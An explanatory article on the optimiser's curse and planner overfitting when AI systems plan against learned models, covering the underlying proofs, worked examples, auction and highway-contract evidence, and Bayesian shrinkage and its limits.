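# The optimiser's curse and overfitting when AI systems plan against learned models of users, markets or environments

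## What does it mean to plan against a learned model?

The optimiser's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate. It can occur whenever someone scores several options with some error in each score and picks the highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect in a study of decision analysis, a field that ranks alternatives by measures such as expected net present value. They showed that it occurs even when the individual estimates are unbiased.

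AI systems are subject to the optimiser's curse when they plan against a learned model, which is an estimate of how an environment, a user or a market responds to actions. An algorithm fits the model to data on what followed past actions. A search procedure then looks for the plan with the highest predicted value, and the system uses that plan in the world. The search can try an enormous number of plans, and every prediction contains some error, so it has many chances to select a plan that only looks good.

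In the simplest version, the planner treats the fitted model as if it were correct, which Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call certainty equivalence. This approach can start producing good decisions from little data when an environment follows simple rules but requires complicated behaviour. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, add that a fitted model can be reused for a new task without going back to the data.

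### A robot, a music service and a trading strategy

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot system from Meta. The researchers took a network already trained on video and fitted a predictor to less than 62 hours of footage of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The predictor takes the current camera image and a candidate sequence of movements, and computes a compressed description of the scene that would follow. The planner samples many sequences, keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to a picture of the goal, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. The arm makes only the first movement of the resulting sequence before the planner starts again from a new image. In two laboratories that did not appear in the data, the arm came within 4 centimetres of its target on simple reaching tasks.

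In *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues at Spotify (2023) fitted a user model to sessions in which the service had shuffled the songs at random. The model predicts whether a listener will finish a track, skip it or play it beyond a set time. Thirty tracks from a pool of a thousand allow about 10^89 playlists, far too many to test on people, so a software agent learned to build playlists one track at a time in a simulation based on the model. In a week-long live test, the agent's listeners finished 10% more tracks per session than listeners to the default playlists, but the confidence interval ran from 27% fewer to 47% more, so the test doesn't establish whether the agent beat the default.

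In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Predictions and Control for Limit Order Books* (2019), Wei, Wang and colleagues modelled the list of outstanding buy and sell orders for one stock on the Hong Kong exchange. They fitted the model to 61 days of data from early 2018, trained a trading policy entirely inside it, and tested the policy on 19 days of data from April.

The robot runs a new search at every step, while the playlist and trading systems search in advance by training on simulated experience. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls the second approach "background planning". ("World model" is a common name for a learned model of an environment.) Both approaches expose the system to the model's errors.

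### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually set these problems up as a Markov decision process. In the music service, the *state* is the system's description of the present situation, which consists of the listener's tastes, the time of day and the tracks already played. An *action* is the choice of the next track. The *transition model* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier, so the state has to include any past information that still affects what happens next. Each step brings a *reward*, here the predicted probability that the listener finishes the track. A *policy*, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A plan is either a policy or a fixed sequence of actions.

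The value of a policy is the total reward it brings on average, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and less than 1. It sets the *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead a planner takes into account. The horizon is ten steps when γ is 0.9 and a hundred when γ is 0.99. If no single reward exceeds 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1−γ).

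In the simplest case, fitting a model means counting. If an action led from one state to another in seven of ten recorded trials, the estimated probability is 0.7. A policy's *true value* is its value under the real transition probabilities and rewards, and its *estimated value* is its value under the model's. An estimate is *unbiased* if its errors would average to zero over many datasets of the same kind. Estimates that are unbiased for policies fixed in advance can still be biased for the policy selected because its estimated value is highest. Unbiased transition probabilities also don't guarantee unbiased values, because, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out, value is not a linear function of those probabilities.

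The model's estimates contain two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic uncertainty* is the kind that more data would remove. For example, we can barely estimate the share of listeners who finish a song from five recorded plays, but we can estimate it closely from fifty thousand. The other kind is randomness, which remains however much data we have, since nobody can say whether the next listener will finish. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents a way to account for epistemic uncertainty when planning, which is to learn a distribution of models that fit the data, draw several models from it, and compute a plan's expected return under each.

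How much harm an error does depends on whether the system can keep learning. In *online* learning, the system acts in the real environment, sees the result and updates, so trying an overrated action tends to reveal the error. In *offline* learning, it has only a fixed dataset, and Wei and colleagues observe that a policy then has trouble correcting its own deviations. The outcome depends heavily on *coverage*, meaning how well the data represent the situations and actions that a policy would reach. Chi and colleagues note that covering every state and action is often unrealistic, and is unnecessary if the aim is to find one good policy.

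### Disappointment and regret

Suppose a planner chooses a plan that its model predicts will earn 12. The plan earns 9, and the best available plan would have earned 10. *Disappointment* is the predicted value of the chosen plan minus its true value, which here is 3. *Regret* is the true value of the best available plan minus the true value of the chosen one, which here is 1.

Disappointment can be large when regret is small, and vice versa. A model that overrates every plan by 100 produces a disappointment of 100 but no regret, because it still ranks the plans correctly. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to the original paper, give figures for a less contrived case, a choice among three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If all three are equally good, picking the highest estimate produces an average disappointment of 0.85 but no regret. If their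 true values are three units apart, average disappointment falls to 0.07 and the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time.

In the opposite case, the planner chooses a plan that earns 5, matching the model's estimate, but another plan, estimated at only 4, would have earned 10. Disappointment is zero and regret is 5. Regret can never exceed the disappointment plus the amount by which the model underestimated the best plan (here 0 + 6), because the chosen plan's estimate was at least as high as the best plan's. Lowering estimates to remove disappointment can therefore still leave a good deal of regret.

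Disappointment is also easier to observe than regret. Measuring it requires a prediction and enough outcomes to average out luck, whereas measuring regret requires knowing what the untried plans would have earned. But even an accurate measurement of disappointment doesn't show what caused it. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared predicted with received returns for several planners. Each prediction was about 2 too high when the planners looked ten steps ahead, and about 2.5 too high at thirty. But the researchers had fitted the values to lean high, and planners with different search methods showed nearly the same gap. They found no evidence that their combined method, which adds gradient-based optimisation to sampling, exploited the model more than sampling alone did.

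Only a wrong ranking of plans can produce regret, and some researchers define the problem that way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when their true order is the reverse. The Spotify simulator passed a loose test of this kind, because its scores for four policies lined up with the live results. But Tomasi and colleagues had rescaled those scores to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison is evidence about ranking and cannot show how far the raw predictions overshot.

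### Three causes of a shortfall

A plan can fall short of its prediction for three separate reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Every estimate contains some random error, and this alone makes a search for the highest estimate favour plans whose errors happened to be positive. It can happen even in entirely familiar situations. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) uses the example of an investor who picks the strategy with the best historical record.

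Planning into poorly covered situations means steering towards states and actions for which the model has little or no data, where its predictions may be far too favourable. More data of the same kind would not correct this error, because they would also cover those situations poorly.

People or markets can react to the plan, changing their behaviour because the system acts on them. For example, other traders may adjust their prices in response to a run of large orders. Even a model that described them perfectly before the system acted can then become wrong.

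Experiments can sometimes distinguish between planners finding states that a reward model overrates and the optimiser's curse. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied robot planners that search for the behaviour scored highest by a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would rate an output. On a drawer task with synthetic labels, the score for what the robot did rose sharply while the true return fell. The paper interprets this as the planner finding states that the reward model overrates. On another task, and with labels from real people, the score fell too. The paper attributes this to the optimiser's curse, because plans that looked good when they were made did not hold up once the planner re-planned. This interpretation is plausible, but it rests on whether a single measure rose or fell, and both mechanisms could operate in the same run.

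The Meta team also worried about poor coverage, so they limited each movement of the arm to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were relatively unlike the training data. Poor coverage does not ruin every plan, however. *World Action Planner* (2026) reports adapting a model to a real robot with only ten failed attempts, and one of its illustrations shows the model correctly predicting the placement of a purple can, a task absent from those attempts.

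In the Hong Kong trading study, Wei and colleagues wanted their model to capture the effect of trades on prices, but their test left that effect out. They report that the policy stayed profitable in "the real market", which was a recording of past prices that could not move in response to a new order. The same limit applies to any replay of history, which *Model-based gym environments for limit order book trading* (2022) lists as one of three ways to build a practice market, along with fitted models and populations of simulated traders.

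### Overfitting by a predictor and by a planner

A predictor overfits when it matches accidents of its training data and so does worse on new cases. In *planner overfitting*, a plan fits the accidental errors of a model learned from limited data. The learned model plays the role of the training set, and the policy that of the prediction rule. Arumugam and colleagues found a pattern familiar from prediction in small, randomly generated environments: planners under some restraint did better in the true environment than planners that optimised fully, and the best amount of restraint shrank as the data grew. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) draws the same parallel for one-off decisions, since a decision chosen for its results on a dataset tends to look better there than it will on new data.

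The parallel is weaker for testing. An ordinary test of a predictor averages its errors over cases much like those it learned from, but a planner chooses which predictions to rely on. Suppose a model estimates the value of a thousand plans. It correctly values 999 of them at 10, but it values the last at 50 when that plan is worth nothing. The average error is only 0.05, yet the planner picks the worthless plan. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the general point that optimisation can exploit the errors of even a highly accurate model.

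Researchers nonetheless often cite a model's predictive accuracy to argue that its predicted gains are valid. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed research that uses a fitted model to evaluate the policies derived from it, and found that 25 of the papers (47%) made this argument, some without measuring accuracy on held-out data. The survey also warns that the problem may be worse for restricted models, such as linear ones, than for flexible machine learning. If so, switching to a simpler model, the standard remedy for an overfitted predictor, may leave the plan no less overfitted.

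## Why does the chosen plan disappoint when every estimate is unbiased?

When a planner picks the option with the highest estimate, errors in the estimates influence the choice. Smith and Winkler proved that this is enough to make the chosen option turn out worse than estimated, on average.

### The proof

Let V(a) be the true value of an option a, and V̂(a) its estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, so V̂(a) equals V(a) on average. Let c (for "chosen") be the option with the highest estimate, and b (for "best") the option with the highest true value. They may be the same option.

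1. V̂(c) is at least V̂(b), because the planner chose the highest estimate.
2. V(c) is at most V(b), because no option is worth more than the best one.
3. So V̂(c) − V(c) is at least V̂(b) − V(b). In other words, the disappointment is at least as large as the error in the estimate of the best option.
4. The true values alone settle which option is best, and the errors play no part in it. The estimate of b therefore has an average error of zero, which means that the average disappointment cannot be below zero.

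Nothing in the proof requires the errors to be independent, equally large or normally distributed.

Average disappointment is strictly above zero if an option other than b has some chance of getting a higher estimate than b. This holds even if the only such option is tied with b for best, so that choosing either is correct, because the planner will still pick the one with the more favourable error. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a narrower condition, that surprises are unpleasant on average if the estimates might lead to a wrong choice.

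The proof also implies that regret exceeds disappointment by at most the amount by which the model underestimated the best plan. With unbiased estimates, that amount averages zero, so average regret is never larger than average disappointment.

### How large is the disappointment?

In Smith and Winkler's example of three equally good options, the average disappointment of 0.85 is simply the average of the highest of three independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. For the highest estimate to fall below the truth, all three errors would have to be negative, which happens one time in eight. With ten options it happens less than once in a thousand times. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, compares the highest estimate to the best grade in a set of exams. (Ben-Haim uses "regret" for what is here called disappointment.)

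With two equally good options, the average disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations. It rises to 1.16 with five options and 1.54 with ten. *What causes post-decision disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) gives 1.74 for fifteen. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a passage from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* that gives about 2 for thirty.

The highest error grows slowly with the number of options because very large normal errors are rare. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the highest of n errors averages at most σ√(2 ln n), whatever the correlation between them. This limit is about 5.3 standard deviations for a million options and about 20 for the 10^89 possible playlists in the Spotify study. The average can exceed it if extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

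Equal options are the worst case in one sense, since even perfect estimates would give no reason to choose one over another. Smith and Winkler also spaced the three true values evenly and found that disappointment shrinks as the gap between them widens. The figures in their 2006 article showed it shrinking much too fast because of an error in their simulation. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the error, and Smith and Winkler published new figures in 2007, but Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old ones.

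| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment, 2006 | Average disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

When the gap is 2, the planner chooses correctly 92% of the time but still overestimates its choice by a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Disappointment is therefore poor evidence that someone chose badly. Average regret follows a different pattern from disappointment. The table implies that it rises from zero when the options are equal to at least 0.27 at a gap of 1, where 27% of choices are wrong and each wrong choice loses one or two units. It then falls to about 0.16 at a gap of 2.

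Disappointment is smaller when the estimates share their errors. Smith and Winkler's example has two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the chosen estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors are always the same, the estimates tie and the average error is zero. For equally good options whose normally distributed errors all have the same pairwise correlation ρ, the average disappointment is √(1−ρ) times its value for independent errors. With ten options and a correlation of 0.9, it drops from 1.54 to 0.49 standard deviations of the error.

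This matters for learned models because two plans that agree on most of their steps also share most of their errors. The search can therefore have far fewer independent chances to find a lucky error than there are plans. The shared error can still raise or lower every prediction at once in any one dataset, and it averages out only over many datasets.

### When some estimates are noisier than others

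So far all the estimates have been equally noisy. When they aren't, the curse also affects which option is chosen. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels include a large random error, and five of them show more than 50. The highest shows 60. Someone who trusts the labels picks that box and gets 45 coins, which is 15 fewer than its label showed (the disappointment) and 5 fewer than the first box held (the regret).

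Vilkkumaa and Liesiö constructed a case in which removing a bias makes the choice worse. Ten options have widely varying true values, and their estimates are all about 2 too high but otherwise fairly accurate. Ten others have true values close to zero, and their estimates are almost unbiased but have noise with a standard deviation of 10. The best option is probably in the first group, but the highest estimate is much more likely to come from the second. Subtracting the bias lowers the first group's estimates, which makes an option from the second group even more likely to be chosen. On average, the option chosen after this correction is worth about 0.40 less than the one chosen without it.

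A planner that takes its estimates at face value tends to favour the options it has least evidence about. This happens even if the estimates for those options are not too high on average, so the problem is distinct from a model's systematic overrating of unfamiliar situations. To correct for it, the planner must treat noisy estimates differently from precise ones, as Bayesian methods do.

### Many small choices

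The curse can arise even when each decision has only two options. Gelman (2026), in a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, describes a decision tree in which chance assigns a case to one of several groups and the decision maker then picks one of two options for that group. A music service that chooses between two songs for each type of listener faces a tree like this. An analyst might value the whole tree by taking the higher estimate in each group and averaging over the groups. The result is too high because picking the higher estimate favours overestimates in every group.

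Averaging over more groups does not reduce the bias, although it would mostly cancel ordinary random errors. If the two options are equally good in every group and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate in each group is too high by 0.56 on average, and so is the average over a thousand groups. A policy has the same structure as this tree, since it specifies an action for each state.

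Gelman stresses that the decisions may be perfectly good, and that the problem is the naive estimate of what they will earn. The example comes from *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, a 2007 paper that Gelman wrote with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, independently of Smith and Winkler.

### From oil leases to decision analysis

The best-known relative of the optimiser's curse is the *winner's curse* in auctions. Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three employees of the oil company Atlantic Richfield, introduced the term in a 1971 article on bidding for drilling rights. The company had once won everything it bid on in a lease sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* reports that the three had the job of preventing a repeat.

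One argument was that a company bidding for tracts tends to win the ones it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued, even if its estimates are right on average. *On Competitive Bidding* later examined this hypothesis with a formal model and found that it holds much more generally.

Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, distinguishes two versions of the curse. In the severe version, the winner loses money by paying more than the prize is worth. In the mild version, the winner is disappointed because the prize is worth less than they estimated, but they may still make a profit. The optimiser's curse resembles the mild version.

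Laboratory auctions show how strong the effect can be. In 48 auctions, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson sold business students jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Selecting the highest bid more than offset the low estimates. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, groups of three to five bidders usually made a profit, while groups of six or seven lost an average of $0.88 per auction. The larger groups bid more aggressively, even though bidders with more rivals have more reason to be cautious about their own estimates.

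The evidence from real oil leases is less clear. Thaler cites an analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico from 1954 to 1969, which found that firms lost an average of $192,128 per lease in present value. Another team studied the same sales with a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, and concluded that firms would have profited even at constant real oil prices. But this team also calculated that 12 of 18 frequent bidders would have earned more by bidding less. This suggests that some bidders overvalued the tracts or allowed too little for the winner's curse, even if the industry as a whole made money.

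Others noticed the same kind of selection outside auctions. Smith and Winkler cite a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on the "apparent bias" of revenue estimates for capital investment projects. They also took the term *postdecision surprise*, meaning the realised value of a choice minus its estimate, from a 1984 article by J. Richard Harrison and James March. A negative surprise is a disappointment.

The winner's curse and the optimiser's curse have similar mathematics but arise in different situations. In the auctions that Capen and colleagues studied, many firms each estimate the value of one prize, and the firm with the highest estimate tends to win. Each firm sees only its own estimate and can protect itself by bidding less. In the optimiser's curse, one decision maker estimates the value of many options and picks the highest, without bidding against anyone. Researchers who study data-driven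 decisions often call this the winner's curse too, as in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*.

*Regression to the mean* is a broader statistical pattern in which unusually high or low measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, whether or not anyone makes a decision. Songs with the highest completion rates in a small sample will tend to do worse in the next sample, and songs with the lowest rates will tend to do better. The optimiser's curse concerns only the top of the ranking, because the planner chooses from there. Most of the options that would have beaten their estimates are among those the planner rejects, so nobody sees how well they would have done.

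### Disappointment in highway contracts

Organisations are often disappointed by the projects they select. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö cite studies in which companies overstated the revenue of about 80% of their capital investments, and in which 90% of large transport projects exceeded their budgets, by an average of 27.6%. The usual explanation is that forecasters are too optimistic or deliberately misleading. Selection is another possible explanation, but the two are hard to separate because nobody learns what the rejected projects would have cost.

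Vilkkumaa and Liesiö tried to separate them for 5,610 highway projects that California's transport department, Caltrans, commissioned between 2000 and 2014. Caltrans chose the contractor with the lowest bid in 86% of cases. A low cost estimate here corresponds to a high value estimate. The winning bids totalled $24.88 billion and the final payments $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö began with the 131 projects that received only one bid. There were no rival bids to choose between, so any average error had to come from the estimates themselves. They used these projects to estimate the typical bias and noise of a bid, then modelled the effect of choosing among several bids on the rest. They attributed 67% of the overrun to selection and 24% to systematic bias, with 9% unexplained. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 49% to 82% for selection and 0% to 45%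 for systematic bias.

The share attributed to selection may be too high because the model treats the bids' errors as independent, a limitation Vilkkumaa and Liesiö acknowledge. All contractors price the same list of materials, and Caltrans engineers estimate the quantities. If the engineers underestimate the amount of asphalt, every bid on that project will probably be too low, and shared errors of this kind reduce the effect of selection.

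Contractors also respond to how Caltrans chooses. They can raise their unit prices for items whose quantities they expect to grow and lower them for others, which keeps the total bid low while increasing the final payment. This is an example of the third cause of a shortfall, people reacting to the plan, but the study's method counts it as part of systematic bias.

In a simulation where systematic bias caused 44% of the disappointment, a standard regression on only the chosen options attributed all of it to bias. The method that also used the estimates for rejected options attributed about 49% to bias. An organisation that discards the estimates for options it rejects may therefore blame its forecasters for a shortfall that its own selection produced. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö warn that penalising forecasters would then do little to reduce the shortfall.

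## Does Bayesian correction remove the curse?

Smith and Winkler proposed correcting each estimate before choosing, by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. The planner starts with a model of the noise in each estimate and a *prior*, a probability distribution over the true values before any estimates arrive. Bayes' rule combines these with the estimates to give a *posterior*, the distribution over the true values given the estimates. The planner then picks the option with the highest posterior mean instead of the highest estimate. If the prior and the noise model are right, average disappointment is zero.

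### The shrinkage formula

Suppose the true values come from a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and each estimate equals the true value plus independent normal noise with variance σ². Then:

posterior mean = w × estimate + (1 − w) × m, where w = 1/(1 + σ²/τ²)

Bayesian correction moves an estimate towards the prior mean, which is called *shrinkage*. Noisier estimates move further. When the noise variance equals the prior variance, the estimate moves halfway.

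Shrinkage can reverse a ranking. If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, option A, with an estimate of 3 and a noise variance of 4, has a w of 0.2 and a posterior mean of 0.6. Option B has an estimate of 1.5 and a noise variance of 0.25, so its w is 0.8 and its posterior mean is 1.2. The planner should pick B, although A has a 27% chance of being better.

The blogger titotal (2026), in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50 for half the programmes (w = 0.8) and 200 for the other half (w = 0.2). An evaluator who took the estimates at face value picked one of the noisier programmes 93% of the time, and would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring those programmes. After shrinking the estimates,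 the evaluator picked a better-measured programme 90% of the time and saved more lives than with any other strategy tested.

If all the options have the same prior and the same noise, shrinkage doesn't change their ranking, so it makes the forecast more accurate but doesn't reduce regret.

### Why the average disappointment is zero

The planner's choice depends only on the estimates, so the planner picks the same option in every case where a given set of estimates arises. Across those cases, the option's true value averages to its posterior mean by definition, so the average disappointment is zero. This holds for every set of estimates, so the average disappointment is also zero overall.

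A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's explanation of why the original estimates lack this property. The estimates are unbiased if we hold the true values fixed and let the errors vary. But a planner has only the estimates, not the true values, so it needs predictions that are right on average given those estimates.

The guarantee holds on average over problems whose true values follow the prior, but it can fail for any particular problem. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise variance is also 1, and ten options are each worth exactly 0. The highest estimate averages 1.54, and shrinkage only halves the disappointment, to 0.77. Other problems from the same prior offset this, because in them the chosen option is worth more than its posterior mean.

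Bayesian correction also leaves some regret. Choosing by posterior mean earns at least as much on average as any other rule based on the same estimates, but the planner will still sometimes pick the wrong option.

### Estimating the prior from the options

A planner can often learn the prior from the options themselves. A *hierarchical model* treats the prior's mean and variance as unknown and estimates them along with the options' true values. Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did Gelman's 2007 paper. *Empirical Bayes* is a simpler version that estimates the prior from the data and then treats it as known.

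Suppose a music service has scores for several hundred songs, with an average of 5 and a variance of 10. Based on the number of plays, noise accounts for 6 of that variance. The true values must then have a variance of about 4, which makes w equal to 0.4. A score of 12 shrinks to 5 + 0.4 × 7, or 7.8.

Charles Stein proved in 1956 that some shrinkage estimators have a lower expected total squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are, if there are at least three values and the noise is normal with the same known variance for each. This holds even when the options are unrelated. But the result covers only the total error, and reducing that doesn't guarantee a better choice. The estimate for a truly exceptional option may get worse, because shrinkage pulls it down along with estimates that were high by luck.

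Pooling options in this way usually assumes that they are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the estimates we have no reason to expect any option to be better than another. This may be false if some songs are by famous artists, or if product changes come from very different teams. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed for Meta that tries to allow for such differences. Meta tests product changes in randomised experiments and launches those that do well. The method estimates the variance of the prior from past experiments, sets its mean at zero, and shrinks large estimates proportionally less.

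If the noise and prior variances are both 1, the standard formula cuts an estimate of 10 to 5, while Meta's method cuts it only to 9.6. This preserves a real breakthrough that a narrow prior would have heavily discounted, but also an estimate that is large because of a measurement fault, and a search over many options is likely to find such faults. The researchers report less bias than with existing methods in simulations and on Meta's data.

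### Is a Bayesian immune to selection?

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that Bayesians need no special adjustment for having picked the highest estimate, because a posterior already accounts for all the data. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) describes this as the predominant view among Bayesians until recently.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, illustrated the argument with simulated drug compounds. The prior variance was 1 and the noise variance 4, so the formula gives w = 0.2. Senn took 500 compounds at random and 500 that each had the highest estimate in a group of ten, then fitted a line to each set, relating true values to estimates. The slope was 0.19 for the random compounds and 0.20 for the winners. An estimate of 4 therefore implied a true value of about 0.8, whether the compound was picked at random or as a winner.

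The correction doesn't grow with the number of options. According to Senn, this is because the prior already describes the whole population of compounds, so the other estimates add no information about the winner.

The other compounds' estimates do add information if the compounds belong to a class whose average is uncertain. In another of Senn's examples, one compound has an estimate of 3 and the others average 1, with a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5. If the true values are independent, the posterior mean for the top compound is 2. With 100 compounds, Senn's formula gives about 1.0 if all of the prior variance comes from uncertainty about the class average, 2.0 if half of it does, and 2.2 if a quarter does. Senn calls this dependence on the prior "disturbing".

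Even in this model, the fact that a compound came top makes no further difference to an analyst who has used all the estimates, though it does matter to one who kept only the winner's. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) defines selection bias as the posterior mean given only the winner's estimate, minus the posterior mean given both that estimate and the fact that it was the highest.

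Selection also matters when someone filters repeated measurements of the same thing. Mudd and colleagues note that the ordinary posterior is enough if a company tests many different product changes and launches the winners. If it tests one change several times and analyses only the successful tests, it also has to model the filtering. A planner that simulates one plan many times and reports only the best run has the same problem.

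### When the prior or the noise model is wrong

A very wide prior almost removes the correction, though an analyst who knows little in advance might choose one to be cautious. With a prior variance of 100 and a noise variance of 1, w is 0.99. If ten options are all worth 0, the average disappointment falls only from 1.54 to 1.52. García Rasines makes the general point in *Selective Inference* that a wide prior gives nearly the same results as taking estimates at face value.

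Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, observes that priors vague about a value are "infinitely informative about themselves", meaning that they commit the analyst to an exact distribution of true values. Establishing such a distribution from evidence might take hundreds or thousands of known effects.

A mistake about the noise can be just as damaging. If the analyst in the ranking example thinks option A's noise variance is 0.25 when it is 4, A's posterior mean is 2.4 instead of 0.6, and the planner still picks the wrong option. Empirical Bayes doesn't solve this, because the spread of the estimates mixes real differences with noise. In the music example, a total variance of 10 could be 6 from noise and 4 from real differences (w = 0.4), or 2 from noise and 8 from real differences (w = 0.8). Past predictions and outcomes could show which split is correct, but titotal points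 out that good outcome data tend to exist where uncertainty is already low.

When several options share an error, treating their errors as independent leads to overcorrection. Empirical Bayes also does not remove an error common to every option, because it shrinks the estimates towards their average, which contains the same error. If a simulator overrates every plan by 100, the average is also 100 too high, and shrinkage leaves the whole error in place.

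The formula is least reliable for options unlike those that informed the prior, such as plans that lead into situations with little data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* constructs an example in which the model is accurate on average and the data come from randomly assigned treatments. The treatment that looks best lies where data are sparse, and the model predicts a large benefit from it when the real benefit is zero. The error comes from the form of the model, so shrinkage that accounts only for random noise in the data would not correct it.

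### The dispute over "wrong-way reductions"

In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Luke Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Christian Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell (and not the Smith of Smith and Winkler), disagreed in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He argued that the solution is a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something we usually don't have, in this case a well-founded prior.

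Christian Smith accepts that Bayesian correction may work very well for organisations with many past estimates and precise measurements of the results. But charities often consider new kinds of programme with no such record. Analysts can then rely on intuition or give every possibility equal probability, though Smith argues that ignorance is not a probability distribution. Reasonable people might put the chance of an unprecedented event at 10%, 1% or 0.001%, and the decision could depend on which figure they choose.

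In a discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic argued that a bad prior is a separate problem from the optimiser's curse, because it would also spoil the estimate for an option picked at random. Another commenter countered that the mathematical guarantee holds for any prior, so it only shows that the planner's beliefs are consistent with each other. The commenter added that selection can magnify the harm from a prior that doesn't match the world.

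That commenter gave an example in which the planner wants the coin that lands heads most often. In a small version, the planner knows that one coin lands heads 70% of the time. Eight others are fair, but the planner considers every frequency of heads equally likely for each. It flips each of the eight twice, and any coin that shows two heads gets a posterior mean of 75%. At least one coin shows two heads 90% of the time, so the planner picks the best coin only 10% of the time, slightly less often than if it had chosen at random.

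The critic answered that the planner simply had the wrong prior. That's correct, but the number of options still matters. With one fair coin instead of eight, the same prior would lead to the wrong choice only a quarter of the time.

Doing without explicit priors doesn't remove the curse either. Christian Smith suggests favouring options that look good under several models. The critic points out that picking the option that looks good under the most models is also a selection, so the winner will tend to have been lucky in how many models favoured it. titotal adds that relying on gut feeling introduces errors of its own.

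GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, but it multiplies its estimate for deworming by 0.13 because the evidence for an effect on income comes almost entirely from one experiment. titotal warns that adding a full correction could correct for the same luck twice.

The two sides mostly disagree about how often planners have the knowledge the formula requires. A large music service or advertising platform may be able to compare thousands of predictions with outcomes, which is close to the situation in which Christian Smith endorses the method. A planner cannot make that comparison for actions that nobody has tried.

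### Averaging over whole models

When all the predictions come from one learned model, the prior can cover the model itself, including its transition probabilities and rewards. The posterior then weights each possible model by how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. A Bayesian planner picks the plan with the highest average value under these weights. The argument for zero average disappointment still applies, provided the prior is right.

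Averaging over models can lead to a very different choice from planning against the most probable one. Suppose three models have posterior probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Plan A is worth 10 under the first and nothing under the others, while plan B is worth 6 under all three. A planner that uses only the most probable model picks A and expects 10, but A is worth only 4 on average. A planner that averages over the models picks B, which is worth 6.

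The planner has to average each plan's value across the models before choosing a plan. If it instead found the best plan under each model and averaged those values, it would get 7.6. No plan can achieve that, because the planner must choose before the right model is known.

Averaging the models' parameters into a single model doesn't work either. Suppose a listener's probability of continuing after each song is either 0.8 or 1, and the two values are equally likely. The chance of continuing ten times is 0.11 in the first case and 1 in the second, for an average of 0.55. A single model that uses the average probability, 0.9, predicts 0.35.

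A planner can usually draw only a few models from the posterior. The search may then find a plan that does well in those few by luck, which is the optimiser's curse again. Drawing more models reduces this error, but not any mistake that all the models share, such as leaving out how listeners will react to the plan. Where there are no relevant data, the posterior depends on the prior and on extrapolation from other data. If these make an untested plan look good, averaging over the models gives the planner no reason to avoid it, which is why many methods for offline reinforcement learning add an explicit penalty for uncertainty.

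## Why does planning over many steps make the error larger?

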